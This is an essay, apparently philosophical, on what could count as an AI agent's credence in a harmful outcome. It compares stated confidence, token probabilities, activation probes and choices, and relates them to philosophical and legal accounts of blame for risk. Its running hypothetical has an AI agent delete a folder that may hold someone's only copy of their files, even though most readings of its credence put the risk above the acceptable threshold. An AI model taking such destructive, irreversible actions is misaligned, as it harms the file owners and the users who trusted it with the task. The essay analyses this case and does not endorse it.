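# Which internal states count as an AI agent's credence in a harmful outcome

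## What a credence is and how one might be read from a language model

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that a proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Philosophers, statisticians and economists use credences to explain how people act under uncertainty. Credences also matter in ethics, because how much people blame someone for risking harm to another usually depends on how likely that person thought the harm was. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also run as agents that edit code, browse the web and manage files, and they can do damage in the process. If such an agent could deserve blame, which is a separate question, judging it would require knowing how likely it thought the harm was. Several numbers obtained from a language model could count as that credence, and they may differ.

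It is hard to say exactly what a credence is, even for people. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses Amy, who is 50% confident that the post office has delivered her package. Amy knows that the package has either arrived or not, so the objective chance is already 0 or 1. Her 0.5 therefore describes her own state of mind, and Lennertz defends the view that this state is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports delivery. In the usual objection, a mathematician tells Amy that the package arrived if and only if a certain theorem is true, and she cannot tell whether it is. She now knows that her evidence settles the matter one way or the other, so she should not believe that it supports delivery to degree 0.5, yet 50% confidence still seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a middling probability as a guide to action without committing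 herself to its truth. The dispute matters in practice for language models because a system can generate the sentence "the probability is 50%" as a remark about evidence or chance, which leaves open how confident the system itself is.

### A folder that may be someone's only copy

One case will serve throughout, and every number in it is invented. A user asks an AI agent to free disk space on a shared machine. The agent finds a large folder that could be somebody's only copy of their files. Deleting it gains 1 if the deletion proves harmless and loses 99 if it destroys the only copy; leaving it alone gains and loses nothing. Write p for the agent's credence that deletion will destroy the only copy. The expected value of deleting is then

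(1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p,

which is above zero only when p is below 0.01. An agent that values the outcomes this way should delete only if it puts the risk under 1%. The agent deletes the folder.

### Three views of what makes a credence real

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes a long-standing dispute in decision theory between mentalists and behaviourists over what makes it true that an agent has a particular credence, such as 5% in the loss. For a mentalist, a credence is a psychologically real state that, together with the agent's utilities (how much it values each outcome), causes what the agent does. If the agent had a 5% credence in this sense and deleted the files anyway, then either it cared less about them than the payoffs imply, or something other than weighing the odds produced the deletion. On this view, an agent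 can have a credence that a particular choice doesn't reveal.

Behaviourists treat a credence as a construct that an observer derives from the agent's preferences. The classic result is the statistician Leonard Savage's. Suppose an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) and the sure-thing principle (whoever would prefer A to B whether or not an event happened prefers A to B before finding out). An act here is a rule that assigns an outcome to each way the world might be. Then exactly one set of credences, paired with a utility scale whose zero and unit are free to choose, represents the agent as maximising expected utility. On this view, a credence is nothing more than part of that representation. A single act reveals little, though. Deleting the folder indicates a credence under 1% only if the loss weighs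 99 times as much as the gain. For an agent that weighed it 10 times as much, deletion would maximise expected utility at any credence below one in eleven, about 9%, so the same act would be consistent with a credence of 5%.

Interpretationism, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is the view that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as a whole. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a recent formulation: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Because the predictions only have to be good enough, this formulation, unlike Savage's approach, allows for noisy behaviour. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat a belief as a hidden number that each output reflects imperfectly, and they test whether one such number can predict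 a model's answers and decisions. They also point out that people's judgements shift with the framing of a question and break the rules of probability, yet few would conclude that people have no beliefs.

The choice between mentalism and behaviourism affects blame, because blame depends on what the agent was aware of as it acted. A mentalist can hope to find a state that was present when the agent ran the delete command, while a behaviourist can only point to the agent's pattern of preferences.

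### From text to tokens, activations and instances

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. In Keeling and Street's example, the question is "Who directed Fight Club?", and the first pick might be "David" and the next "Fincher". Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

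To compute probabilities from its input, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which successive layers revise based on the tokens that came before. These temporary numbers are the activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare the weights to what a person believes without thinking about it and the activations to what the person has in mind at the moment, a familiar distinction in philosophy. Training has two main phases. Pre-training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts existing text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them so that it tends to give answers that human or AI raters judge good. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out some of its text as commands.

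One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, so it matters whose credence is in question. An instance is the weights together with one context, meaning the instructions, files and earlier messages that the model is processing. Suppose one instance has read a log confirming that the folder has a backup, while another with the same weights has seen no log. It would be odd to give them a single credence about data loss. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers attributes what he calls the "quasi-beliefs" of these systems to threads of conversation rather than to the abstract model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) accepts that simultaneous instances can hold contradictory beliefs, and compares this to one person believing different things at different times. For the deleted folder, the natural candidate for the holder of the credence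 is the instance that issued the command, since only that instance had the evidence in its context when it acted.

### Four readings of one credence

The simplest way to find out how likely the agent thinks a loss is is to ask it. A model's reply, whether a percentage or a phrase such as "very unlikely", is its stated confidence. In the disk-space case, the agent answers 5%. That number is sampled text, so another run might have produced a different one.

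One can also read the probability the network assigns to an answer before a reply is sampled. In this example, when the model is asked whether deleting the folder will lose data, the token probability for "yes" is 20%. Researchers who cannot see these probabilities often repeat the question and count the answers. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 runs, they infer a confidence of about 95%. For one-token answers and plain random sampling, these frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of runs grows.

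A probe instead uses the model's activations, which are its internal numbers. It is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers alone. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. For the disk-space agent, researchers might train a probe on past deletions, some harmless and some not. In this example, the probe outputs 60% for the folder.

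The last reading is the agent's betting disposition, meaning which bets and risky choices it would accept. Given the payoffs of 1 and −99, the agent deletes the folder as if the risk were under 1%. The other three readings all put the risk above 1%, so by any of them, an agent with those values should have left the folder alone.

A reading can be evidence for a credence without being the credence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, illustrate this with tracks in the snow, from which a walker can learn which animals have passed even though the snow has no knowledge of animals. Similarly, the 60% might reflect information about data loss that is present in the activations but plays no part in what the agent does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as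 a belief. The state should tend to be accurate, fit coherently with related states, appear across different subjects, and typically help to generate the output, a condition the paper calls "use". A probe's success on one set of examples establishes at most some accuracy on those examples.

The three views treat the readings differently. For a mentalist, all four are symptoms of a state that an investigator still has to identify. A behaviourist takes the choices as basic and can discount the 5% as mere talk. An interpretationist would look for the credence that best fits everything the agent says and does, which might not equal any of the four numbers. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a proposition more directly, as the probability that it assents when asked, divided by the total probability that it assents or dissents. On their account, the token probabilities, properly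 combined, determine how strongly the model believes something and are not just evidence of it. But the definition concerns beliefs that a model reveals in answering, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

### Confidence in an answer and credence in a harm

Much of the research on "confidence" in language models measures how sure a model is of its answers to test questions, which is different from its credence in a harmful outcome. Keeling and Street describe evaluators as increasingly interested in this kind of confidence. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and reports 90%, the number refers to the proposition "my answer is right". Evaluators have an answer key, so they can grade such numbers. Calibration is the match between probabilities and frequencies, so about 80% of the answers given 80% should be correct. Discrimination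 is how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation.

A credence in harm is a degree of belief that a particular act will have a particular harmful effect, which is different from confidence that an answer is correct. Confidence in an answer gives a credence in harm only when the question is about the harm itself. An agent that answers "no" to "Will deleting this folder destroy the only copy?" and is 95% sure of its answer has in effect given the harm a probability of 5%. If the question was instead which command would free the most space, the agent could be 99% sure that deleting the folder is the right answer, and be correct, but this would not show what it expected to happen to anyone's files. The agent might also run the command without producing an answer that someone could grade.

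Small differences in confidence also matter more in the disk-space case than on a quiz, where it hardly matters whether a model is 97% or 99.5% sure. If the model answers "no, nothing will be lost", those figures leave risks of 3% and 0.5%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. A model that reports its confidence only in steps of five points cannot express either risk. Good calibration on general-knowledge questions is therefore weak evidence about small risks of serious harm. Experiments that ask about both a state of the world and a decision that depends on it are closer to the disk-space case. For example, Smolin and Wilder ask models whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease.

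### Whether language models have credences at all

Keeling and Street, both then at Google, think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They argue that researchers who call a model 75% confident generally mean it literally. Those researchers want honest models, and worry that a model might merely imitate the numbers a well-calibrated person would give. That worry makes sense only if the model has its own level of confidence, which its answers could misrepresent. Keeling and Street add that these researchers must mean credence in the mentalist sense, because they cite models' reports and answer frequencies as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would cite consistent choices.

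The evidence that language models have credences is inconclusive. A model's own reports of confidence are weak evidence, because training teaches it to reproduce the way people talk, including how they talk about being sure. Keeling and Street put more hope in inference to the best explanation. Models have navigated simulated spaces by text command and then described the layout, and internal degrees of confidence about the layout would explain how. But statistical patterns in language might also explain it, if they are good enough to predict the right words. Probes strengthen the case somewhat. They can classify sentences as true or false from a model's activations with better than chance accuracy, which means the activations contain information about truth. Yet the states they detect might not be beliefs, since a probe could also succeed by reading desires that happened to line up with the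 truth, if the model had any. And even a belief-like marker for true and false need not come in degrees, as a credence does.

This last doubt applies to the folder case. If an agent's activations only sorted deletions into safe and unsafe, the agent might have a belief about data loss but no credence of 5%, 20% or 60%. A probe would still return an intermediate number, because this kind of classifier outputs values between 0 and 1.

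Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, are far more sceptical. They argue that marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and that because conventions vary, only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes settle which convention is in force. When someone remarks that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, the speaker's intention determines whether the remark is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Language models, they argue, lack the attitudes required. If they are right, the agent's "5%" does not state a risk, and the "yes" with a token probability of 20% is not assent. The argument applies less directly to the probe and the deletion, which do not depend on words in the same way. Its weak point is the premise that models lack the relevant attitudes, which is close to the question in dispute. Anyone who found belief-like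 states in a model's activations or conduct would have grounds to reject that premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do allow that people can gain true beliefs from the outputs, so an operator could treat the 5% as a useful warning and still deny that the agent believed it.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a narrower doubt, about whether the internal states of a purely pre-trained model are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a person who imagines being a head chef has made no mistake. The standard for a purely pre-trained model's internal states is how well they help to predict text, and even an accurate internal picture of the world would be there for the sake of prediction. Fine-tuning can change this if it rewards truthful answers although, as they acknowledge, human raters can reward only what they take to be true. The agents people use to work on their files have usually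 had some fine-tuning of this kind, so the objection is weaker for them than for a purely pre-trained model.

Keeling and Street later co-wrote a more favourable argument. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) hold that ordinary practice gives a default reason to ascribe beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models, unless some special reason defeats it. Failures on particular tasks often do not defeat it. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" receives the word as a few chunks, without direct access to its letters, so the error is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People sometimes rate a combination of two events as likelier than one of the events alone, and psychologists do not conclude that they cannot judge probabilities. By the same reasoning, conflicting readings of an agent's credence would not by themselves show that it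 has none. But the argument would need to go further to establish a default reason to ascribe numerical credences.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires. Coding agents have strengthened the case. They break a goal into parts, run tests and revise plans that fail, and it is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of what the agent believes about the code. But users set the goals, many sessions begin with no memory of earlier ones, and small changes of wording can alter what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein regard that instability as potentially the most serious threat to the case. They consider the reply that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits with treating the instance as the bearer of the credence. Interpretationists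 therefore have a stronger case for credences than they did in 2024, because working agents produce far more behaviour that needs interpreting. A mentalist still has to find a state that comes in degrees and that played some part in the deletion.

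## What awareness of a risk blame requires

Whether someone deserves blame for a harm normally depends on how much control they had over their actions and what they were aware of when they acted. Philosophers call the awareness requirement the epistemic condition on moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John has an excuse if he mistook the button for a light switch through no fault of his own, but not if he knew what it did and could see Mary. Blame may also require John to be aware that the act was wrong, or that he had an alternative. Awareness of consequences is the relevant kind here because a credence in a harmful outcome is about an act's consequences.

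This awareness need not be knowledge. In a case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, and kills his wife with it. Dorfman believed the powder was poison but didn't know it, because he had no good reason to trust the chemist. His belief seems to be enough awareness for blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists credences alongside beliefs as states that could meet the awareness requirement, although most of the debate is about beliefs that a person simply has or lacks.

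Two invented cases illustrate the disagreements. On Monday, a neighbour tells Nadia that children cross the road just after a blind bend. On Friday, thinking about a meeting, she drives around the bend at her usual speed and hits a child. She hasn't thought about the warning since Monday. In the second case, Tom sincerely says his dog is harmless, yet he keeps his own toddler out of any room the dog is in and puts on thick gloves before taking its bowl away. One afternoon he leaves the dog alone with a neighbour's daughter, and it bites her.

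### Recklessness, knowledge and negligence

Criminal law has terms for these differences. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that American states such as Hawaii and New Jersey have adapted, recklessness means that a person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that their conduct will cause the harm in question. Ignoring the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. A person causes a harm knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. A negligent person, as SCOTUSblog puts it, should have been aware of the risk but was not.

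The Model Penal Code treats knowledge as worse than recklessness and recklessness as worse than negligence, a ranking that the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan set out in *The Essence of Culpability*. Justice Elena Kagan explains that reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk of injury, which is less serious than acting with purpose or knowledge (quoted in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*).

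A dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* describes a hypothetical case in which a man drives through a neighbourhood at 80 miles per hour and paralyses a child. He consciously disregarded the risk of hitting someone, though he didn't mean to hit her and wasn't practically certain that he would hit anyone. If the thought of hitting someone had never occurred to him, he would have been negligent at most, even if he had driven at the same speed and caused the same injury.

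### Whether the danger must be in mind

An occurrent belief is one that a person has in mind at the moment. A dispositional belief is one they hold even when they aren't thinking about it, as someone asleep still believes that fire burns. Michael Zimmerman argues that blame requires an occurrent belief. He reasons that an agent can't intend to heed or ignore a belief that isn't occurrent, and so can't deliberately act on it or in spite of it. The belief then plays no part in the agent's reasons for acting, so it can't make the agent culpable. On this view, Nadia is not directly to blame for hitting the child.

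Nadia might still be indirectly to blame. *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Montminy 2021) gives the simplest case. Shasta feels her head nodding but drives on, falls asleep and hits another car. She was unaware of the car, but she is to blame because she had decided to keep driving. Rosen builds a sceptical argument on this idea. Someone who acts in ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is their fault. Since nobody can choose what to believe, the fault must lie in some earlier act, such as ignoring a warning sign. If they did that in ignorance too, that ignorance must also be their fault, and so on back to an act they did while fully aware that it was wrong. On this argument, Nadia is to blame only if she realised on Monday that she might forget, knew that she ought to do something about it, and did nothing. Rosen adds that such moments are very hard to identify,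 even in one's own past, so judgements of blame are rarely secure.

Most philosophers conclude that the requirement is too strict. One objection is that it would let people escape blame by taking care not to think about the risks they run. Another is that a belief may shape a decision without being occurrent, which would defeat Zimmerman's argument. For example, someone who decides to go to the park may consciously think only that they need a break, but their background beliefs that the park is pleasant and that friends often gather there can also be among their reasons. But this objection doesn't show that Nadia is to blame, because her belief about the children had no effect on how she drove.

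Neil Levy once sided with Zimmerman and Rosen, but in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) he relaxed the requirement, so that the information need only be "personally available". *Recklessness and Responsibility* (Albuquerque 2024) explains that such information must be easy for the agent to retrieve and use in reasoning, and must also be "online", meaning that it is already guiding behaviour. A word from a passenger might have brought back Nadia's memory, but the memory wasn't guiding her. Something about the danger guides Tom every time he reaches for the gloves, but he sincerely denies the danger when asked, so he can't easily reason from it. By this test, neither of them is directly to blame. The test is based on fairness, since Levy had argued in 2009 that people can reasonably be expected to do only what they could arrive at by explicit reasoning, and nobody can reason explicitly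 from information they are unaware of.

Ishtiyaque Haji would be less forgiving of Tom. In Haji's example, Susan wants to fit in with friends who think taxes are illegitimate, and she talks herself into consciously judging that she needn't pay. Unconsciously, she still believes that not paying is wrong. Haji calls her "unconsciously aware" of this and holds that she is to blame. Tom's case has more evidence of a hidden belief, because the gloves and the closed doors are hard to explain otherwise. But he might be acting from a habit left over from an earlier dog. If he stopped taking precautions whenever the dog was muzzled, that would be better evidence that he is responding to the danger.

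Albuquerque thinks people have used the word "conscious" to cover several separate questions: whether the agent has the belief at that moment, how much attention she is giving it, and how easily she can recall it. A woman driving to the shops may be reciting her grocery list and still believe, at that moment, that she should turn right at the next light. Her belief is occurrent even though her attention is elsewhere. For blame, Albuquerque requires an occurrent belief that the act is risky, but not attention to that belief. So Nadia would be to blame if the children had been at the back of her mind while she rehearsed for her meeting, but not if they had left her mind entirely. The distinction seems right but is hard to apply, because Nadia's driving could look the same either way.

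### Blame without awareness

On capacity views, blame does not require any awareness of the risk. George Sher's main example is Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. This has never taken long, but today she has to sort out a dispute that lasts hours. She forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She bears the dog no ill will, and leaving it for what she expected to be a few minutes was not an unreasonable risk. Sher holds that she is still directly to blame, because she had the evidence and the mental capacity to realise what was happening, and her failure to do so came from traits that make her who she is, such as her devotion to her children. By this standard Nadia is also to blame, since she had heard the warning and nothing stopped her from remembering it. Tom probably is too, since he had plenty of evidence about the dog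 in his case, and his affection for it may be what keeps him from drawing the conclusion.

Ordinary judgements give this view some support. In a 2019 study that Albuquerque describes, Samuel Murray and colleagues asked people about Randy, who promises to pick up ingredients on his way home and forgets. Different versions of the story changed how much he cared about the errand and how much stress he was under. Participants still blamed him when he was stressed, but less. However, Randy's errand was minor, and people who know how a story ends tend to overestimate what its characters knew. Levy objects that tracing a lapse to someone's psychology shows nothing about how much they care. Capacity is also hard to define, because Alessandra "could have remembered" only if she does remember in enough similar situations, and it is unclear which situations count. Capacity views fit the way people react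 to forgetting, but they are less able to explain why a lapse deserves blame and not just regret.

On quality-of-will views, blame is a response to what an act shows about the agent's concern for others. Matthew Talbert argues that people can be blameworthy even if they don't realise that they are acting wrongly, because their acts can still express the judgement that other people's interests don't matter. Most philosophers who hold these views still require the agent to be aware of the likely consequences. If John thinks the button turns on a light, pressing it can hardly express contempt for Mary's safety. Montminy argues more generally that an explanation of how an act can show ill will must already include requirements about what the agent knows.

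On most of these views, Nadia's lapse does not by itself make her blameworthy. Angela Smith disagrees about some lapses, because forgetting a friend's birthday can reveal how little one cares. Tom is in a worse position than Nadia because he protects his own child from the dog but leaves somebody else's alone with it, which suggests that the other child matters less to him. That conclusion requires him to have some awareness of the danger, but the awareness might not have to be conscious. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huckleberry Finn deserves praise for helping Jim escape from slavery, although Huck thinks he is doing wrong, because he is responding to Jim's humanity without being able to bring it to mind. If she is right, Tom could be blameworthy even if he is only unconsciously aware of the danger.

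### How likely the harm must seem

An agent with a 5% credence that deleting a folder will destroy someone's files does not believe that it will. If foresight required believing that the harm would happen, nearly everyone who risks other people's safety would be excused. Philosophers therefore usually require a belief that the harm might happen, without saying how likely it must seem. Lawyers are more explicit about knowledge. The *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) require awareness that a result is "practically certain", but only awareness of a "high probability" for existing circumstances. There is no figure for recklessness, and according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, it is impossible to define precisely which risks a person may not ignore.

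One reason is that the acceptable level of risk depends on what the act is for. The commentary notes that someone may take even a substantial risk for a proper purpose, as a surgeon does. At the other extreme, Albuquerque imagines a soldier who shoots at a distant civilian out of boredom. The chance of a hit is minute, and the soldier is still reckless. The disk-space calculation, put in general terms, covers both cases. If an act gains G when it turns out harmless and loses L when it causes the harm, and the agent's credence in the harm is p, its expected value is negative when

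p > G / (G + L).

This gives the 1% threshold for the folder. In the soldier's case, the gain counts for nothing, so any risk is too much. This calculation leaves out rights and fairness, which may rule out some risks that it allows.

The p in this formula is the agent's own probability, but G and L should be what the outcomes are really worth. Albuquerque gives the example of Becca, who drives home drunk because the alternatives are expensive and wrongly thinks that this justifies the risk. Her mistake does not excuse her. Alexander and Ferzan agree that whether a risk is justified does not depend on whether the agent thinks it is. If an AI agent attached no value to other people's files, that would not entitle it to put them at risk.

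The formula determines when a risk is unjustified, but not when an agent has foreseen the harm. A workable minimum for foresight is that the agent has a higher credence in the harm if it acts than if it doesn't. Without this comparison, a careful reasoner who never rules anything out would count as foreseeing every accident. Suppose a disk-space agent has a credence of 0.5% that data will be lost if it deletes a folder, and zero if it leaves the folder alone. It has foreseen the loss, but the risk is small enough to be justified. If its credence in the loss from deletion is 5%, it has still foreseen the loss, but the risk is too great. Zimmerman would also require a credence of any size to occur to the agent as a conscious thought. On capacity views, the relevant credence is the one the agent ought to have reached.

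On quality-of-will views, the exact credence matters because it affects what the deletion shows about how much the agent cared about the files. An agent that maximises expected value will delete the folder only if it weighs the loss at less than (1 − p)/p times the gain, where p is its credence in the loss. That limit is 19 times the gain at a credence of 5%, 4 times at 20%, and two-thirds at 60%. In the example, the loss should count 99 times as much as the gain. The same deletion could therefore show that the agent cared too little about the files or that it hardly cared about them at all, depending on its credence.

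Theorists also disagree about whose estimate of the risk should count. Suppose a builder throws bricks off a roof, sure that there is almost no chance of hitting anyone, although people often walk below. Alexander and Ferzan judge how reckless the act is by the builder's own estimate. Albuquerque uses the estimate a reasonable person would make from the builder's evidence, and requires the builder only to believe that there is some risk. Now take an agent whose credence in data loss is 0.5% when its evidence supports 20%. Alexander and Ferzan would not call it reckless, because 0.5% is below the threshold, but Albuquerque would. An investigator who follows Alexander and Ferzan therefore needs to measure the credence to within a fraction of a percentage point, whereas for one who follows Albuquerque it can be enough to show that the agent believed there was some risk.

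A credence must also be about the right event. Some philosophers, including Zimmerman, think the agent must foresee the specific kind of harm that occurs. Others accept a general expectation that someone will get hurt. Albuquerque combines the two, requiring an occurrent belief in the general risk and a readiness to recognise the specific one. In his example, Scott lets an inexperienced friend practise shooting, and the gun explodes because of a badly made cartridge. Scott foresaw an injury, but nothing in his mind would have led him to foresee one from an exploding gun. The same distinction matters for probabilities. A coherent agent's credence that someone will lose a file can't be lower than its credence that someone will lose their only copy of a file, and it may be far higher. The first credence could therefore greatly overstate how far the agent foresaw the loss of an only copy.

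### Tests for a reading

These arguments suggest five tests for any state that might count as an agent's foresight of harm. The state should be about the harm itself, not a related question such as whether a command will work. It should come in degrees, so that it can be compared with a threshold. It should be present when the agent acts, except where blame traces to an earlier choice, as Shasta's does. It should be available for the agent to use in deliberation. And it should guide what the agent does.

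A state guides a choice when it influences the choice, so that a large enough change in the state would tend to change what the agent does. The agent can still choose to risk the harm. Zimmerman allows for acting in spite of a belief, and the man driving at 80 miles per hour was aware of the risk he chose to run.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for belief in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes much the same four. A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and only some of the standards match the tests for blame.

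A state is accurate if it is mostly right on questions whose answers researchers know and the model should know. Blame doesn't require the particular credence to be accurate. Albuquerque describes a lodger who sets fire to a sofa, believing that the neighbours may be at home. They are away, but the lodger still seems blameworthy for the risk he thought he was taking. Accuracy across many cases is some evidence that a state tracks the world, but it isn't conclusive. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that scored above 80% on common facts. The scores fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences with "not", so the probes had been detecting something other than truth.

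Coherence requires credences to obey the rules of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. It is relevant to the tests of subject matter and degree. If a state assigns 60% to "the files will be lost" and 90% to "the files will survive", there is no single credence in the loss to compare with a threshold. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity across subjects a pragmatic requirement, and an agent could be blameworthy without it. But uniformity matters to an investigator who has trained a probe on geography and wants to apply it to data loss.

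Of the four standards, use comes closest to guidance. Herrmann and Levinstein would check it by altering the state and seeing whether the output changes. In one of their examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. But a state that a model tends to use might have played no part in a particular deletion, and blame concerns the particular act. The four standards also don't require a state to be available to deliberation. Like whatever makes Tom reach for his gloves, a state in an AI agent might affect which command comes next even if the agent couldn't report it or reason about it.

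Which tests a state must pass depends on the account of blame.

| Account of blame | About the harm | Comes in degrees | Present when the agent acts | Available to deliberation | Guides action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious belief (Zimmerman, Rosen) | Yes | To judge the size of the risk | Yes, as a conscious thought | Yes | Yes, even if the agent acts in spite of it |
| Easy retrieval (Levy) | Yes | To judge the size of the risk | Yes, though not necessarily in mind | Yes | Yes |
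| Capacity (Sher) | The agent could have recognised the harm | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Quality of will (Talbert) | Yes | To judge how little the agent cared | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

Unlike the other views, capacity views allow for blame even when the agent has no credence in the harm. A probe could still provide relevant evidence. If it found information about data loss in the agent's activations, that might help show that the agent could have recognised the danger, even if it never did.

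## Stated confidence

To get the disk-space agent's "5%", someone words a question, the model may write out some reasoning, the network evaluates the text so far, and a program samples a number. The question's wording alone can make the answer useless for judging blame. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models rate one of their own earlier answers by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). On a scale like this, an agent that puts the risk of data loss at 0.5% and one that puts it at 5% would choose the same phrase, yet only the first should delete the folder.

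Rewording the question also changes a model's stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had models from two families re-rate the same answers to 100 trivia questions, using reworded prompts with the same meaning. The ratings shifted by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Confidence that the models stated along with their answers still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.95. Such ratings can therefore rank answers by reliability, but a shift of 4 points is four times the threshold for the folder. Shifts might be smaller for risks close to zero, which trivia questions don't test. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tone can also inflate stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token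 probabilities, and that asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities does not by itself make it do so.

### How the network arrives at a number

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, using the question and its answer, or it might evaluate the answer while writing it, store the result and retrieve it on request. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two accounts, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. The model received a trivia question, its own short answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Language models process text from left to right, so the activations at the line break cannot reflect the request that follows it. If those activations carry information about confidence, the model formed it without being asked.

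The researchers first replaced the answer's activations with averages from other trials, which erased the model's information about its answer and lowered its confidence ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations one position at a time. Restoring them at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered almost none. In another experiment, they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The rating dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating, and swaps between two high-confidence trials caused no such shift. The line-break activations therefore carry information about confidence, not just a copy of the answer. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations, also worked at the line break.

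Kumaran and colleagues also traced how information about the answer reaches the confidence rating. A network's processing at one token draws on earlier tokens through attention, which researchers can block between chosen positions. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect arose in earlier layers. The information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. However, the 21% figure comes from a shortened prompt. With the original prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens between them.

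The model stores more than a record of how easily it produced the answer. The token probabilities of the answer explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Intervening at the position where the model picks the first word of its answer did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and exam questions, and in most of their tests on a reasoning model. They think ratings come mainly from a stored evaluation, but not necessarily only from it.

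In all these experiments, the model answered a question before it rated anything. An agent that deletes a folder may never have answered a question about data loss, so it may have no stored evaluation of that risk. If it stores an evaluation of its command, that evaluation could be about whether the command does what the user asked, which isn't what we need to know to assign blame.

### Whether the number is only imitation

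*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) pursues Keeling and Street's objection about imitation, arguing that a model learns how people talk when they are sure but not how often they turn out to be right.

Some evidence from training data suggests that a model's stated confidence can depend more on generic talk about confidence than on material about the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied models whose training texts are public. For each confidence rating, they retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the reply. They then estimated how strongly each example had pushed the model towards its rating. For OLMo2-13B, the examples about the subject had more influence in 0.78 comparisons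 for every one in which the examples about confidence did. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42, so the examples about the subject had more influence overall. These ratios are rough because the retrieval depends on shared words and individual influence scores are noisy.

People also learn from other people how to use phrases like "very unlikely", and their reports can still be informative. How informative a particular report is depends on what caused it. If a model only matched its rating to the text, the same question and answer would always produce the same distribution of ratings. In the swap experiment, the text stayed fixed and the rating changed with the stored state. This is strong evidence that ratings depend on an internal evaluation. But that evaluation could be a kind of imitation, such as an estimate of how sure a person who wrote that answer would sound. The swap cannot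 rule this out, because such an estimate, if stored, would transfer in the same way.

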